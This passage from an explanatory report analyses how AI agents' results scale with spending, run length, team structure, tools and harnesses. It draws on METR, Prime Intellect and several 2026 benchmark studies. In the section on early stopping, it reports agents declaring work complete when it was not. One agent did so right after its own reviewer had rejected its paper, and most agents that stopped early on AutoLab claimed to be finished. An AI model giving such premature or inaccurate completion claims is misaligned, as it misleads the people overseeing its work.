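Hourly costs at the sweet spot ranged from $0.40 for Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to $40 for o3, compared with $120 for a human software engineer. Models' costs were much higher near the end of each curve. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks, and o3 cost $350 an hour at its full horizon of 1.5 hours. Models with longer horizons also tended to cost more per hour. Ord concluded that some of the progress in time horizons came from unsustainable increases in spending, and that practical use would fall further and further behind the headline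 trend.

Ord warned that the evidence was only moderate. The chart covered few models, and METR had estimated the OpenAI models' costs from the price of o1, which may have overstated those costs several times over.

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the nonprofit Redwood Research, replied in *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* that an agent's bill can rise because it takes on larger tasks or because it spends more on the same task. Suppose an agent spends $3 on a one-hour job for which a person would charge $100. If its successor spends $24 on an eight-hour job for which a person would charge $800, the bill has risen eightfold but is still 3 percent of the human price. If the successor instead spends $24 on the original job, the bill rises to 24 percent of the human price, and the agent's price advantage shrinks.

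Greenblatt expected each agent's horizon to rise in proportion to spending at first, as a person's does, and then to flatten. He expected newer models' horizons to keep rising proportionally up to higher levels of spending, and he suspected that most progress in 2025 was of this kind. However, he drew his curves from invented numbers.

A later reanalysis of METR's data, linked in a comment on Redwood Research's blog, tested the idea. For each model, it divided the cost of the agent's work by the cost of a person's on the tasks the model had completed near its 50 percent horizon. The ratio was about 3 percent for frontier models and had not risen as horizons grew. Capping spending at 1/32 of the human cost barely slowed the growth in horizons, which still doubled about every three months.

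The two analyses differ mainly because Ord used the most an agent could spend on any task rather than what it typically spent. GPT-5 completed tasks of one to two hours at a median cost of $1.29, but needed a limit of more than $10 to reach a horizon in that range. The limit has to be high enough to pay for four-hour tasks, because successes on them help raise the fitted horizon. Ord's method then divides that limit by a horizon much shorter than four hours.

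The reanalysis better estimates the cost of a typical success, but its main figure leaves out failed attempts. If those cost as much as successful ones, an agent that succeeds half the time has a cost-of-pass of about 6 percent of the human price. Paying a person to find the failures could easily cost more than running the agent.

Ord's curves are more relevant to whether returns fall. By his figures, raising GPT-5's spending limit from about $10 to $240 extended its horizon from 45 minutes to two hours, an elasticity of about 0.3. Many runs finish early, so actual spending rises less than the limit, and the elasticity with respect to spending is probably higher. Greenblatt expected a similar elasticity beyond the range where the horizon grows in proportion to compute, where eight times the compute might double the horizon on tasks that are easy to check. An agent can therefore be very cheap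 on tasks it usually completes but give poor returns on money spent attempting longer ones.

### Longer runs and newer models

The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* points out that METR's NanoGPT results leave out the newer models Fable 5, Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, all released by the summer of 2026. The AI company Prime Intellect has since tested these models on another version of the speedrun, in which contestants change the training method to reach the target accuracy in as few steps as possible.

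Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes a first experiment in which Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 worked for two weeks in the spring. They carried out about 10,000 training runs, using about 14,000 GPU hours. Opus 4.7 reached the target in 2,930 steps, 2 percent fewer than the human baseline of 2,990. By the time of the next experiment, the human record was 2,600 steps.

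Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* then reported 153 runs with 18 models, some lasting more than eight days. Each agent had eight GPUs, no internet access and a starting point of 3,290 steps. To claim a record, an agent had to train the model eight times and beat the target on average by a margin that luck alone would produce about once in a thousand tries.

The next table, based on results in Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*, shows how much of the gap between the starting point and the human record six of the models closed in their best runs. The last column gives the average elasticity of that progress with respect to time after the first day.

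| Model | Gap closed after 1 day | Gap closed by the end | Length of run (days) | Elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 41% | 82% | 8.7 | 0.32 |
| Opus 5 | 36% | 54% | 2.9 | 0.39 |
| Opus 4.8 | 16% | 39% | 3.0 | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 19% | 36% | 6.1 | 0.36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol Pro | 28% | 34% | 3.4 | 0.16 |
| Sonnet 5 | 25% | 27% | 2.0 | 0.12 |

All six models had diminishing returns, but Fable 5 doubled its progress after the first day and did not level off early. GPT-5.5, one of METR's two best models, closed only 8 percent of the gap in a run of about a day. METR's horizons of up to $3,300 are therefore probably too short for the best models of late 2026.

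The elasticities are rough estimates. Prime Intellect started at least three runs with most models and continued the most promising after 24 hours. The scores at 24 hours include some luck, which makes later progress look slower. The runs also ended at different times, and each step saved is probably harder to find than the last.

Nearly all the agents found similar ideas, but the best ones differed in how they ran experiments. Weaker agents often rejected an idea after one test or after a bug in their own code. Stronger ones repeated borderline tests and retried failed ideas after the rest of the method had changed. When Fable 5 could no longer make gains by changing single settings, it tested pairs of changes that were harmful separately but helpful together. An agent needs this kind of persistence to keep improving at large budgets.

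However, none of the runs produced a fundamentally new method. The successful changes resembled ones in the research literature, which the models may have seen in training. Even Fable 5 did not reach the human record. Prime Intellect also gives no estimate of how much effort that record took people, so the agents cannot be compared with a human curve. Interviews like METR's could supply a rough one with fairly little effort.

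Some agents' curves may flatten because the agents stop early. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), two research agents could check their remaining time and money at any moment, yet both finished having spent less than half of their API budget. One declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own automated reviewer had rejected the paper again. A harness that tells agents to continue, as METR's did, reduces this effect but cannot ensure that they use the extra time well.

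To settle the question, researchers would have to give people and late-2026 agents the same fresh problems at budgets of, say, $1,000, $10,000 and $100,000, including the cost of experiments. They would also have to count only improvements that survive repeated testing and that a maintainer would accept. If agents' gains grew by a smaller percentage than people's with each tenfold increase in budget, on most problems and with each new generation of models, that would be strong evidence that agents' returns fall faster. If the gains grew by the same percentage, agents and people would differ only in price. If agents were still ahead at $100,000 and their gains were growing at least as fast as people's, the claim that people overtake them at large budgets would be wrong for those problems, at least up to $100,000.

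## One long run, many runs or a team: how the division of a budget changes output

METR gave each model in its NanoGPT experiment a single run, so the plateau it measured is for one long run. METR could instead have spent the same $10,000 on ten runs of $1,000 and kept the best result, or on several agents that shared their findings. If either would have produced a larger speedup, the plateau was partly due to how METR divided the budget.

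### Repeated sampling

The simplest way to divide a budget is to make many independent attempts and keep one that works. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k

An agent that solves a task one time in ten has a 65 percent chance of solving it within ten attempts and a 99.5 percent chance within 50.

*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) measured the effect of repeated attempts on five sets of mathematics and programming problems. On SWE-bench Lite, a collection of real software issues, the open model DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9 percent of the issues with one attempt at each and 56 percent with 250. The best system at the time solved 43 percent with a single attempt. Sampling a weaker model repeatedly could also be cheaper than using a stronger one once. Five attempts per issue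 with the DeepSeek model cost $10.80 in total and solved 29.6 percent, while one attempt per issue with Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost $51 and solved 26.7 percent.

Across a whole benchmark, success rises more slowly than the formula for one task suggests, because the problems that remain after a few attempts are those with a very small p. Brown and colleagues found that a simple curve often fits:

share solved = exp(a · k^b)

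The curve exp(ak^b) approximates the share of SWE-bench Lite problems solved by at least one of k attempts. Fitting it to the results at 1 and 250 attempts gives a = −1.84 and b = −0.21. The fitted curve predicts 27 percent at five attempts, close to the measured 29.6 percent, and would not reach 80 percent until about 24,000 attempts.

### The expected best of many attempts

When a task has a continuous score, what matters is how good the best attempt is. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, model this by assuming that the scores of single attempts follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The expected best of N independent attempts is then

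expected best = μ + σ · a_N

where a_N is the expected maximum of N draws from a standard normal distribution. It is 0 for one draw, 0.56 for two, 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for 100.

It grows slowly because very good draws are so rare. The best of N draws lies near the level that one draw in N exceeds. The chance of a draw more than u standard deviations above the mean shrinks roughly as e^(−u²/2), and setting this equal to 1/N gives

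a_N ≈ √(2 ln N)

This approximation is too high for realistic numbers of attempts (3.03 instead of 2.51 at N = 100), so the calculations below use the exact values.

An attempt can also be the work of a team. In the teams that Wang and colleagues tested, each agent had its own workspace, and all the members could post results to a shared forum and read what others had posted. Nobody assigned the work. A team's score was the best submission by any member. With k agents in each team, a budget of B agents buys B/k teams, so

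expected best = μ_k + σ_k · a_(B/k)

One of their tasks was to write a program that classifies the nodes of a graph, with a score out of 100. Single agents averaged 52.1 with a standard deviation of 11.8, and teams of ten averaged 79.0 with a standard deviation of 8.5. For a budget of 100 agents, the model predicts:

100 single agents: 52.1 + 11.8 · 2.508 = 81.7

ten teams of ten: 79.0 + 8.5 · 1.539 = 92.1

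The predicted gain from teams is 12.7 percent. The measured scores were 81.5 and 95.1, a gain of about 17 percent.

Drawing ten samples instead of 100 lowers the teams' expected best result by about one standard deviation, if team and single-agent attempts vary equally. On this task, the teams' mean was higher by 2.3 single-agent standard deviations, which more than offset that disadvantage. The disadvantage also shrinks as the budget grows, from 1.3 standard deviations at 20 agents to 0.73 at 1,000.

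Teams also gain more from a larger budget. Raising the budget from 10 agents to 20 allows a second team, which adds 0.56 of a standard deviation, while ten more single agents add 0.33. Averaged over all 12 tasks, each extra agent in this range raised the teams' score by 1.27 percent and the single agents' score by 0.64 percent.

A team of 100 agents produces only one result, so its expected score is its mean. On the graph task, that mean would have to exceed 92 to beat ten teams of ten.

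### What teams added on 12 tasks

Wang and colleagues ran about 100 single agents and ten teams of ten on each task, using the model Qwen3.8-27B. Every agent worked for 12 hours, except on one cyberattack task, where the limit was six. The next table compares the best of 100 single agents with the best of ten teams on seven of the tasks.

| Task | 100 single agents | Ten teams of ten | Predicted gain | Measured gain |
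|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carleson (mathematical proofs) | 19.0 | 54.8 | +223% | +188% |
| KDA Chunk Forward (GPU code) | 11.8 | 16.5 | +1% | +40% |
| Borden (locating groundwater pollution) | 89.3 | 109.0 | +11% | +22% |
| Multiscale Cantilever (structural design) | 11.5 | 11.7 | −18% | +2% |
| Ad Placement | 77.3 | 77.8 | −28% | +1% |
| Active Learning | 0.56 | 0.55 | −16% | −2% |
| Kimi-Linear Decode (GPU code) | 2.36 | 2.16 | −7% | −8% |

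Teams won on 10 of the 12 tasks, by an average of 27 percent. The median gain was 13 percent, and the Carleson task alone accounts for more than half of the average. Each figure for ten teams is essentially the score of the single best team, because each task had only 10 or 11 teams.

KDA Chunk Forward gives the clearest evidence that a plateau can come from how people divide a budget. The best of 50 single agents scored 11.77 and the best of 100 scored 11.83, so they seemed to have reached their ceiling. Yet the average team of ten scored 13.1 with the same model and the same hours per agent. In Cunningham and Shetty's apple-picking model, more copies of an agent cannot find improvements outside its fixed reach, but here sharing results extended that reach.

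The normal distribution gave the wrong sign for the gain on three tasks. On Ad Placement, some agents failed badly, which raised the standard deviation and therefore the predicted best of 100, even though failures are not evidence of how good the best attempts are. On KDA Chunk Forward, scores clustered just below 12, and the normal curve wrongly predicted that some agents would do much better. A forecast should therefore fit the upper end of the scores. On Kimi-Linear Decode, almost every attempt scored zero, so team members had little to share.

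Very large teams did worse. Wang and colleagues ran single teams of 64 and 100 agents on four tasks, and the average score was lower at 100 than at 64 on all four. Ten teams of ten beat one team of 100 by 8 to 30 percent. Copying is a likely reason. In one run, six of eight teammates resubmitted a colleague's new best solution within ten minutes, which helps a small team but can leave a large one with only one approach. The evidence is thin, with only one or two runs at each of these sizes. The forum may also have contributed, since its index listed only the newest 100 posts and any unread ones. Ten is also not always the best size, since two teams of 50 both scored the maximum of 100 on the graph task.

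Putting one agent in charge also lowered scores. On the Borden task, the best of ten managed teams scored 68.4, while teams without a manager averaged 76.5. The workers had to wait for instructions and could learn about each other's results only through the manager.

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Google Research compared 180 agent configurations. Central coordination improved performance by 80.9 percent on work that divides into separate parts, such as financial analysis, but every kind of team did 39 to 70 percent worse than a single agent on sequential reasoning. A central coordinator is probably more useful when the parts of a job are known in advance than when agents have to discover what works.

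Google's researchers also found that coordination had small or negative returns once a single agent succeeded more than about 45 percent of the time. Wang and colleagues found similar results with a stronger model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. On a task to speed up a vision network, teams beat single agents by 11 percent with a budget of 10 agents but by only 2 percent with 100. On three of the eight tasks, teams and single agents tied throughout.

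A frontier model may also gain little from repeated runs because its scores hardly vary. Wang and colleagues compared five runs of GPT-5.6 Sol with as many Qwen teams as the same money would buy, and the teams won on four of eight tasks. The researchers priced Qwen by GPU time and GPT-5.6 Sol by its token charges, which probably favours Qwen because token charges may include a profit margin.

### Runs that end early

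*Long-Horizon Scaling* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents stop early. It analysed 665 runs of seven models on AutoLab, a set of research-engineering tasks with limits of 2 to 12 hours, and 1,517 runs of nine models on FrontierSWE, a set of software tasks with a 20-hour limit. On AutoLab, agents ended 66 percent of runs themselves, typically after using about a third of the time allowed. On FrontierSWE, 77 percent of runs ended before the deadline.

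Agents tended to stop just after handing in work, whether or not that work had improved their score. On AutoLab, 87 percent of the agents that stopped claimed in their last message to have finished, and only 3 percent mentioned the time. Many could have scored higher by continuing. When one run ended, other runs of the same model with similar scores on the same task went on to gain 4.8 points on AutoLab and 7.2 on FrontierSWE, out of 100.

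To find out how much this affects a budget curve, Zheng and colleagues split the curve's slope into two factors:

slope = share of runs still working × average rate of gain in those runs

On AutoLab, the rate of gain fell from 79.7 points per full budget early on to 9.1 later, while the share of runs still working fell from 81 to 44 percent. Runs that ended early account for about 28 percent of the flattening (ln(0.81/0.44) / ln(79.7/9.1)), and slower progress by agents that were still working accounts for the rest. But early endings can reverse a ranking. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 ranked sixth and seventh of seven models in gain per unit of budget allowed, but first and second in gain per unit of time worked.

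### When to stop and when to restart

A person supervising a stalled agent has to decide whether to give it more time. Zheng and colleagues compared runs of the same model on the same task at the same point in the budget. Each doubling of the time since the last improvement cut the odds of a further improvement in the next step by 8 percent on AutoLab and 26 percent on FrontierSWE, though the AutoLab figure could be due to chance. The time since the last improvement did not predict how large the next one would be.

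The size of a run's next improvement depended on how far the run was behind its siblings. When a run was 10 points below them, its next improvement was 6.5 points larger on AutoLab and 8.7 points larger on FrontierSWE. For example, two runs of the model GLM-5.2 had both stalled for about a tenth of their budget. The run with 65 points then gained another 22.7, while the run with 91 gained 1.0. Part of this pattern arises because a score near the maximum has little room to rise. Among runs with mid-range scores, being behind still gave an advantage, but it was about half to two-thirds as large.

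The stopping rule combines these findings. Let g be the headroom, which is how far a run's best score lies below a reference level for the task. Let π(x) be the chance of an improvement in the next step after a wait of x, μ(g) its expected size, and c the cost of a step in points. The expected net gain from one more step is

π(x) · μ(g) − c

Suppose an improvement closes half the headroom on average, a step is worth taking only if its expected gain is more than 1 point, and the chance of an improvement is 10 percent for a run that has just improved and 6 percent for one that has long been stuck. A step is then worth taking if headroom is above 20 points for the run that has just improved, and above 33 for the stuck one. The supervisor should therefore stop any run with less than 20 points of headroom and continue any run with more than 33, regardless of when it last improved.

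The answer is less clear for a stalled run with 20 to 33 points. Its next step is not worth taking on its own, but an improvement would make further ones more likely. On the real benchmarks, the length of the wait changed the decision in only 20 to 28 percent of steps.

Zheng and colleagues then tested several rules by replaying recorded runs. To simulate a restart, they cut one run short and continued with another run of the same model on the same task.

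| Rule | Compared with | AutoLab (points) | FrontierSWE (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restart when the agent quits, keep the best result | One run | +4.4 | +3.5 |
| The same, but return the last result | One run | −7.7 | −8.6 |
| Also restart after 20% of the budget without improvement | Restarting only when the agent quits | −4.6 | −11.5 |
| Stop when headroom is too small, restart when the agent quits | Best simple rule with equal working time | +5.9 | +5.4 |

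Restarting agents that quit helps mainly because it uses time that would otherwise go unused. The restarts added working time equal to about a quarter of the budget on AutoLab and a fifth on FrontierSWE. Restarting stalled agents does harm because it discards work in progress, often in the runs with the most room to improve.

The headroom rule needs a reference level, which came from other models' scores on the same task. Someone with a new problem will not have those scores. Measuring headroom from the maximum possible score instead still gained 2.4 points on AutoLab, but it does not work on FrontierSWE, where scores are far below the maximum. The replays also assume that an agent would behave the same way if it had less time from the start.

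A harness can prompt an agent to continue instead of restarting it. Hu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) did this in *Infrathon* on 25 tasks that involve speeding up AI software. Three agents that had declared their work complete then improved their scores by 7, 14 and 25 percent. The researchers picked these cases as examples, so typical gains are probably smaller. Across all 150 runs, 135 improved in the second half of their budget, and the median gain was about 3 percent.

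*Stateless Language Agents* (2026) argues that an agent restarted in the same conversation resumes from the point where it decided to stop and largely repeats that decision. No one has compared the two remedies on live runs of the same tasks.

### One long session or several short ones

Dividing a budget into short runs can leave each too little time to succeed. Suppose an agent needs 15 minutes to understand a problem before it has any chance of solving it, and the budget is two hours. One run has 105 useful minutes, three runs have 75 in total, and eight runs have none. If an agent's chance of success per useful minute stayed constant, one long run would always be best. Several short runs are better only if agents become less productive over time, or if some runs start badly and never recover.

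*SEAR* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured this trade-off with agents that write programs to control robots. On RoboLab, its hardest set of simulated tasks, each agent had either one two-hour session or three fresh sessions of 40 minutes. The researchers kept the best of the three programs and tested it from new starting positions.

| Model | Median time to first success | Three short sessions | One long session |
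|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 21 minutes | 48.5% | 46.9% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 36 minutes | 21.1% | 18.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 58 minutes | 57.1% | 61.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 59 minutes | 14.8% | 23.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 88 minutes | 6.4% | 30.1% |

The two models that usually had their first success within 40 minutes did slightly better with short sessions, although the differences could be due to chance. The other three did better with one long session. On another set of tasks, in which the robot had a hidden fault, Claude Opus 5 needed a median of 28 minutes for its first success. It scored 96.7 percent with one hour-long session and 30.6 percent with three 20-minute sessions.

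Time to first success is only a rough guide. On the tasks with hidden faults, GPT-5.6 Sol typically succeeded after 11 minutes but still scored 5 points higher with the long session. Some of the loss from short sessions may be avoidable. Kimi K3 submitted a program in only 10 percent of its 40-minute sessions, compared with 68 percent of its two-hour ones, so a harness that saved unfinished programs might have raised its 40-minute score.

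Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues, in *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling*, offer a reason why length matters so much. They found that the number of tokens an agent needs for a particular task varies within a narrow range on a logarithmic scale. A run far below that range will almost always fail, however often it is repeated. The formula for repeated sampling doesn't account for this because it treats p as fixed, when p depends on how long each attempt lasts.

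The AI-software tasks show a similar pattern. Hu and colleagues compared one run of 12 or 24 hours with four runs a quarter as long, using GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. The best of the four short runs reached 103 percent of the long run's score on single operations, 97 percent on components and 77 percent on complete systems. Astra did better with one long run on all six tasks, while Claude did so on three.

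On some tasks, agents become less productive during long sessions. Wang and colleagues found that the average agent on the graph task improved only from 52.0 to 52.7 points between its sixth and twelfth hours. Running two agents for six hours each and keeping the better result gave 57.6 points for the same total of twelve hours.

Mang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Still Beat Agents in the Long Horizon*, derive a general test for this. Suppose one contestant makes k_a independent attempts and another makes k_b, all from the same distribution of scores. Each attempt is equally likely to be the best, so the first contestant wins with probability

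k_a / (k_a + k_b)

Ten attempts therefore beat one attempt 10 times out of 11. On the Elo scale, which is used to rate chess players, every tenfold increase in attempts adds the same number of points. If a long session's rating rises by less than that per tenfold increase in budget, the remaining budget would be better spent on fresh runs.

The researchers applied the test to a two-week programming contest from 2022. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 improved quickly at first but fell below the line within 24 hours, while the best human contestants rose above it over several days. The comparison covers only one contest and five runs per agent. It also favours the humans, because the researchers chose contestants by their final rank, which tends to select those who improved late. When an agent stopped early, the researchers resumed the same conversation, which may have hurt the agent's performance.

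Other studies disagree about how soon extending a run stops helping. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) found that, for five models, longer interactions stopped improving results or made them worse after a point that varied with the model and the subject. In competitive programming, by contrast, *Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking* (2026) found that refining one solution beat generating separate ones at every budget up to 7.6 million tokens. Combining the two methods worked best and exceeded the level at which refinement alone plateaued, which supports running several attempts that are each long enough to make progress. Parallel attempts also finish sooner, which can justify some wasted compute when results are needed quickly.

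### The need to score every attempt

All these gains depend on recognising the best attempt. When Brown and colleagues raised the number of attempts at a set of mathematics problems from 100 to 10,000, the share that Llama-3-8B-Instruct solved at least once rose from 82.9 to 98.4 percent. But when they had to choose one answer, by majority vote or with a model that scores answers, the share they got right rose only from 40.5 to 41.4 percent. If a verifier accepts wrong attempts, extra runs can also lead to more mistakes.

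Another agent can instead read all the attempts and combine their best parts. *Agentic Aggregation for Parallel Scaling of Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (2026) reports that such an agent beat other ways of combining attempts on six benchmarks with three models. The agent can use a good idea from an attempt that failed overall, but it can also misjudge which ideas are good.

Even a reliable verifier costs money. On the GPU tasks, Wang and colleagues gave each agent its own H100 chip to time its programs, so a team of 100 needed 100 H100s, plus 40 larger chips to run the model. Zheng and colleagues left out the cost of grading and of setting up new runs, which makes restarts look cheaper than they are.

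## How much tools and supporting software add

An agent that speeds up GPU code needs a command line to run its programs, software that passes the results back to the model, and a GPU to time the code on. These are three different inputs, although people call them all tools. Access, such as the command line, lets the agent execute code, search or read data. The harness, which passes results back to the model, also determines how the model uses that access, for example by making it plan first. Experiment compute is the hardware that runs the agent's own programs, and it often costs more than the model's tokens.

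Each of these inputs can affect output as a condition, a ceiling or a multiplier:

Y = a · c · g(m · B)

B is the inference budget, m is a multiplier on it, and g rises from 0 towards 1 as the budget grows. The ceiling is c. The switch a is 0 if the agent lacks something the task requires and 1 otherwise.

Suppose the ceiling is 60 percent and g(B) = 1 − e^(−B), so the agent scores 38 percent at a budget of 1. A tool that doubles m raises that score to 52 percent, and a tool that lifts the ceiling to 80 percent raises it to 51 percent. An evaluator who tested only at that budget could hardly distinguish the tools. At a budget of 5, the agent scores 60 percent without either tool. The first tool adds almost nothing to that score, while the second raises it to 79 percent.

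### Access to code, search and data

*AutoformBench* (Arnal, Rammal and colleagues, 2026) tests how well agents prove advanced theorems in Lean. On 230 tasks with a single gap to fill, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 70.9 percent with tools and 2.6 percent without them, when it had to answer in a single response. The second condition also removed the chance to revise, so the researchers ran another test on 72 problems, removing tools one at a time with a budget of up to $200 per problem.

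| Tools available | Gemini 3.7 Flash (solved) | GPT-5.6 Sol (solved) |
|---|---|---|
| All tools, three runs | 36 to 38 | 43 to 44 |
| No scratchpad for running Lean code | 36 | 45 |
| No search of the Lean library | 35 | 44 |
| No compiling of the whole proof | 24 | 39 |
| No scratchpad and no compiling | 1 | 4 |
| Files only | 1 | 1 |

Agents produce almost no output unless they can run Lean code in some form. The scratchpad and the compiler are substitutes, so the marginal return on either depends on whether the agent has the other. Giving GPT-5.6 Sol the scratchpad adds 35 solved problems when it has no compiler, but none when it has one. An evaluator who removed only the scratchpad would wrongly conclude that agents do not need to run code.

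Giving a model data can add little if the model already knows what the data contains. Arnal and colleagues also took away the textbook with the informal proof of each theorem, and Claude Opus 5 solved 200 of 341 tasks, compared with 204 when it had the textbook.

Information that is harder to work out can be worth much more. In *Long-Horizon Analog Design Bench* (2026), agents design transistor circuits with a simulator, and hidden electrical tests decide whether each circuit passes. The researchers gave some agents a reference design for each task, which showed how the components connect but not their sizes. The reference designs raised DeepSeek V4 Pro's pass rate by 30 percentage points after two hours and by 18.7 points, to 78 percent, after six. GPT-5.6 Sol gained 10 points after two hours but only 0.7 after six. The designs therefore mostly sped up GPT-5.6 Sol, the stronger model, which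 found its own designs given time, but seem to have raised the highest pass rate DeepSeek V4 Pro could reach.

DeepSeek V4 Pro with the reference designs came close to the 80 to 86 percent that GPT-5.6 Sol reached without them. A two-hour attempt with DeepSeek costs about a fortieth as much. A real library of circuits would help less, because it would rarely hold an exact match. General advice on circuit design changed DeepSeek's six-hour pass rate by between −6.0 and +3.3 points.

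Agents may also leave tool access unused. Liu, Wang and colleagues (*Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, 2025) gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a limited number of web searches and page visits for each question in BrowseComp, a benchmark of questions about hard-to-find facts. To compare costs, they added the price of tool calls to the price of tokens.

| Limit per tool | Told what remains? | Correct | Searches used | Cost per question |
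|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | No | 10.3% | 7.9 | 5.2 cents |
| 30 | No | 10.5% | 13.8 | 8.0 cents |
| 100 | No | 12.6% | 14.2 | 9.9 cents |
| 10 | Yes | 12.8% | 8.5 | 6.8 cents |

Raising the limit on tool calls from 30 to 100 barely changed how much the agent searched. When told after each step how many calls it had left, the agent reached about the same accuracy with a tenth of the limit and at 31 percent lower cost. At a limit of 100, the same notice raised accuracy to 14.6 percent. These gains are only slightly larger than the variation between runs, although accuracy also rose with the two other models and on two other benchmarks. Part of the apparent ceiling on tool use may arise because agents don't know how many calls they can make.

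### Planning without the necessary information

A harness can divide an agent's work into stages, and how much each stage helps depends on the information it receives. In *The Organization of Inference*, Zhang and colleagues had two models repair software, with planning and repair sharing one token allowance. In one set of runs with a 12,000-token allowance, agents that planned without seeing the problem report succeeded 29.2 percent of the time. Letting the planner read the report raised this to 45.6 percent, but agents that skipped planning succeeded 55.4 percent of the time.

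The two kinds of planning probably failed for different reasons. When the planner could read the report, 67 of 240 runs never reached the repair stage. Agents succeeded in 63 percent of the other 173, a higher rate than with direct work, although the 67 may have been on harder tasks. These plans seem to have been useful but to have used too many tokens, which would explain why planning beat direct work at 24,000 tokens. When the planner could not read the report, 216 runs reached the repair stage, but only 32 percent of them succeeded because the agents had used tokens on plans that could not address the problem. A single stage can therefore raise the ceiling c while lowering the multiplier m.

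Zhang and colleagues' choice of tasks favoured direct work, because they kept only tasks that one of the models had already solved at least once in three direct attempts at 12,000 tokens. This leaves out problems that an agent can solve only with a plan.

### Changing the harness with the model fixed

On the analog circuit benchmark, GPT-5.6 Sol's pass rates in five harnesses ranged from 56 to 72 percent after two hours and from 80 to 86 percent after six. Pass rates varied more across five models, spanning 54 points after six hours. Time and a better harness look like substitutes here, since the worst harness with six hours beat the best one with two.

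The gap between the best and worst harnesses hardly narrowed when measured by relative failure rate. The best failed 36 percent less often than the worst after two hours and 30 percent less often after six. The experiment is also weak evidence that the harnesses differ at all, because each had only one run per task. In the benchmark's main experiment, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 72, 62 and 70 percent in three two-hour runs with the same harness. Judging by how often it passed a task in one of those runs and failed it in another, the best and worst of five identical harnesses would differ by about 15 points by chance. The experiment is still good evidence that time matters.

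Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé (2026), in *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need*, ran a larger test on machine-learning competitions. Every agent had one A100 GPU, and most comparisons lasted 24 hours. They started with a model that could only write a script and receive error messages, then added one feature at a time. Letting the model use files and a command line directly had by far the largest effect. With that access in place, four ways of searching through possible solutions gave statistically indistinguishable results, and neither helper agents nor parallel sessions produced a significant gain.

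With the model GLM 5.2, one long session in a simple harness earned a medal in 62.5 percent of competitions, compared with 47.1 percent for the best of four published systems. On a second benchmark of open scientific problems, the difference depended on the model. GLM 5.2 beat the best published result on 21.7 percent of tasks in the simple harness and 17.5 percent in a system called AiScientist. Kimi K3 did so on 26.7 percent in the simple harness and 27.1 percent in AiScientist.

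The runs compared had equal time but different costs. A run in the simple harness used about $12 of tokens, against $2 for AiScientist, because the model reread its whole history at every step. With GPU costs of between $24 and $85 included, the simple harness cost 12 to 39 percent more per run. Brilliantov and colleagues also designed the simple harness, and they acknowledge that they may have tuned it more carefully than the others.

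Other tests of strong models found similarly small differences between harnesses. Claude Opus 5 solved 218 of the 341 Lean tasks in Claude Code, Anthropic's harness, and 211 in a basic loop. On most of the tasks that only Claude Code solved, the basic loop had taken the same mathematical approach but stopped too soon. In *SWE-Serve* (2026), a benchmark of 53 engineering tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5 both scored 75.5 percent with a minimal harness. With their developers' harnesses, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 73.6 percent and Opus 5 scored 69.8 percent.

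### Do harness gains fade as models improve?

Brilliantov and colleagues conclude that elaborate harnesses around strong models are no longer worth the effort, because harnesses make up for weaknesses that better models don't have. Results on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software issues, fit that conclusion because scores vary less between harnesses for stronger models. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) lists scores from 23.2 to 38.8 percent for GPT-4o in three harnesses, from 52.8 to 63.7 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and from 74.2 to 76.2 for Gemini 3 Pro in two. The comparison is uneven, since some scores come from the models' developers and the harnesses differ from model to model.

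Training may explain part of the trend. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) describes experiments that trained models without a harness to imitate a model that had one. Models the same size as the one they imitated performed worse than it did, while larger models narrowed or closed the gap.

The opposing view is that harness gains remain large on long, open-ended tasks. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Model*, found support for both views in one experiment, which ran ten Qwen and DeepSeek models in a light harness and in OpenCode, a more elaborate one. On issue repair, OpenCode's advantage fell from 6 points with the weakest Qwen model to 2.7 with the strongest. It was only 0.6 points with the strongest DeepSeek model, although it did not shrink steadily as DeepSeek models got stronger. When agents had to rebuild whole programs,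 only the newest models consistently gained from OpenCode. It raised Qwen3.7-Max's score from 42.9 to 51.7 percent and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's from 45.1 to 52.5 percent.

To find out where the gains came from, the researchers added features to the light harness separately. Helpers for specific jobs, such as comparing the new program's behaviour with the original's, added 5.9 points for Qwen and 4.5 for DeepSeek. Tools for reading and editing files added 4.6 and 3.5 points. Compressing the agent's history cut its input tokens by more than half but lowered scores by 4.9 and 3.9 points, probably because the agents lost details they needed later. All the features together raised Qwen's score by 7.4 points with only 16 percent more input tokens, so the extra tokens were probably not the main cause. In one case, an agent in the light harness tested the original program 133 times and passed 25 percent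 of the tests, compared with 43 times and 68 percent with the added features.

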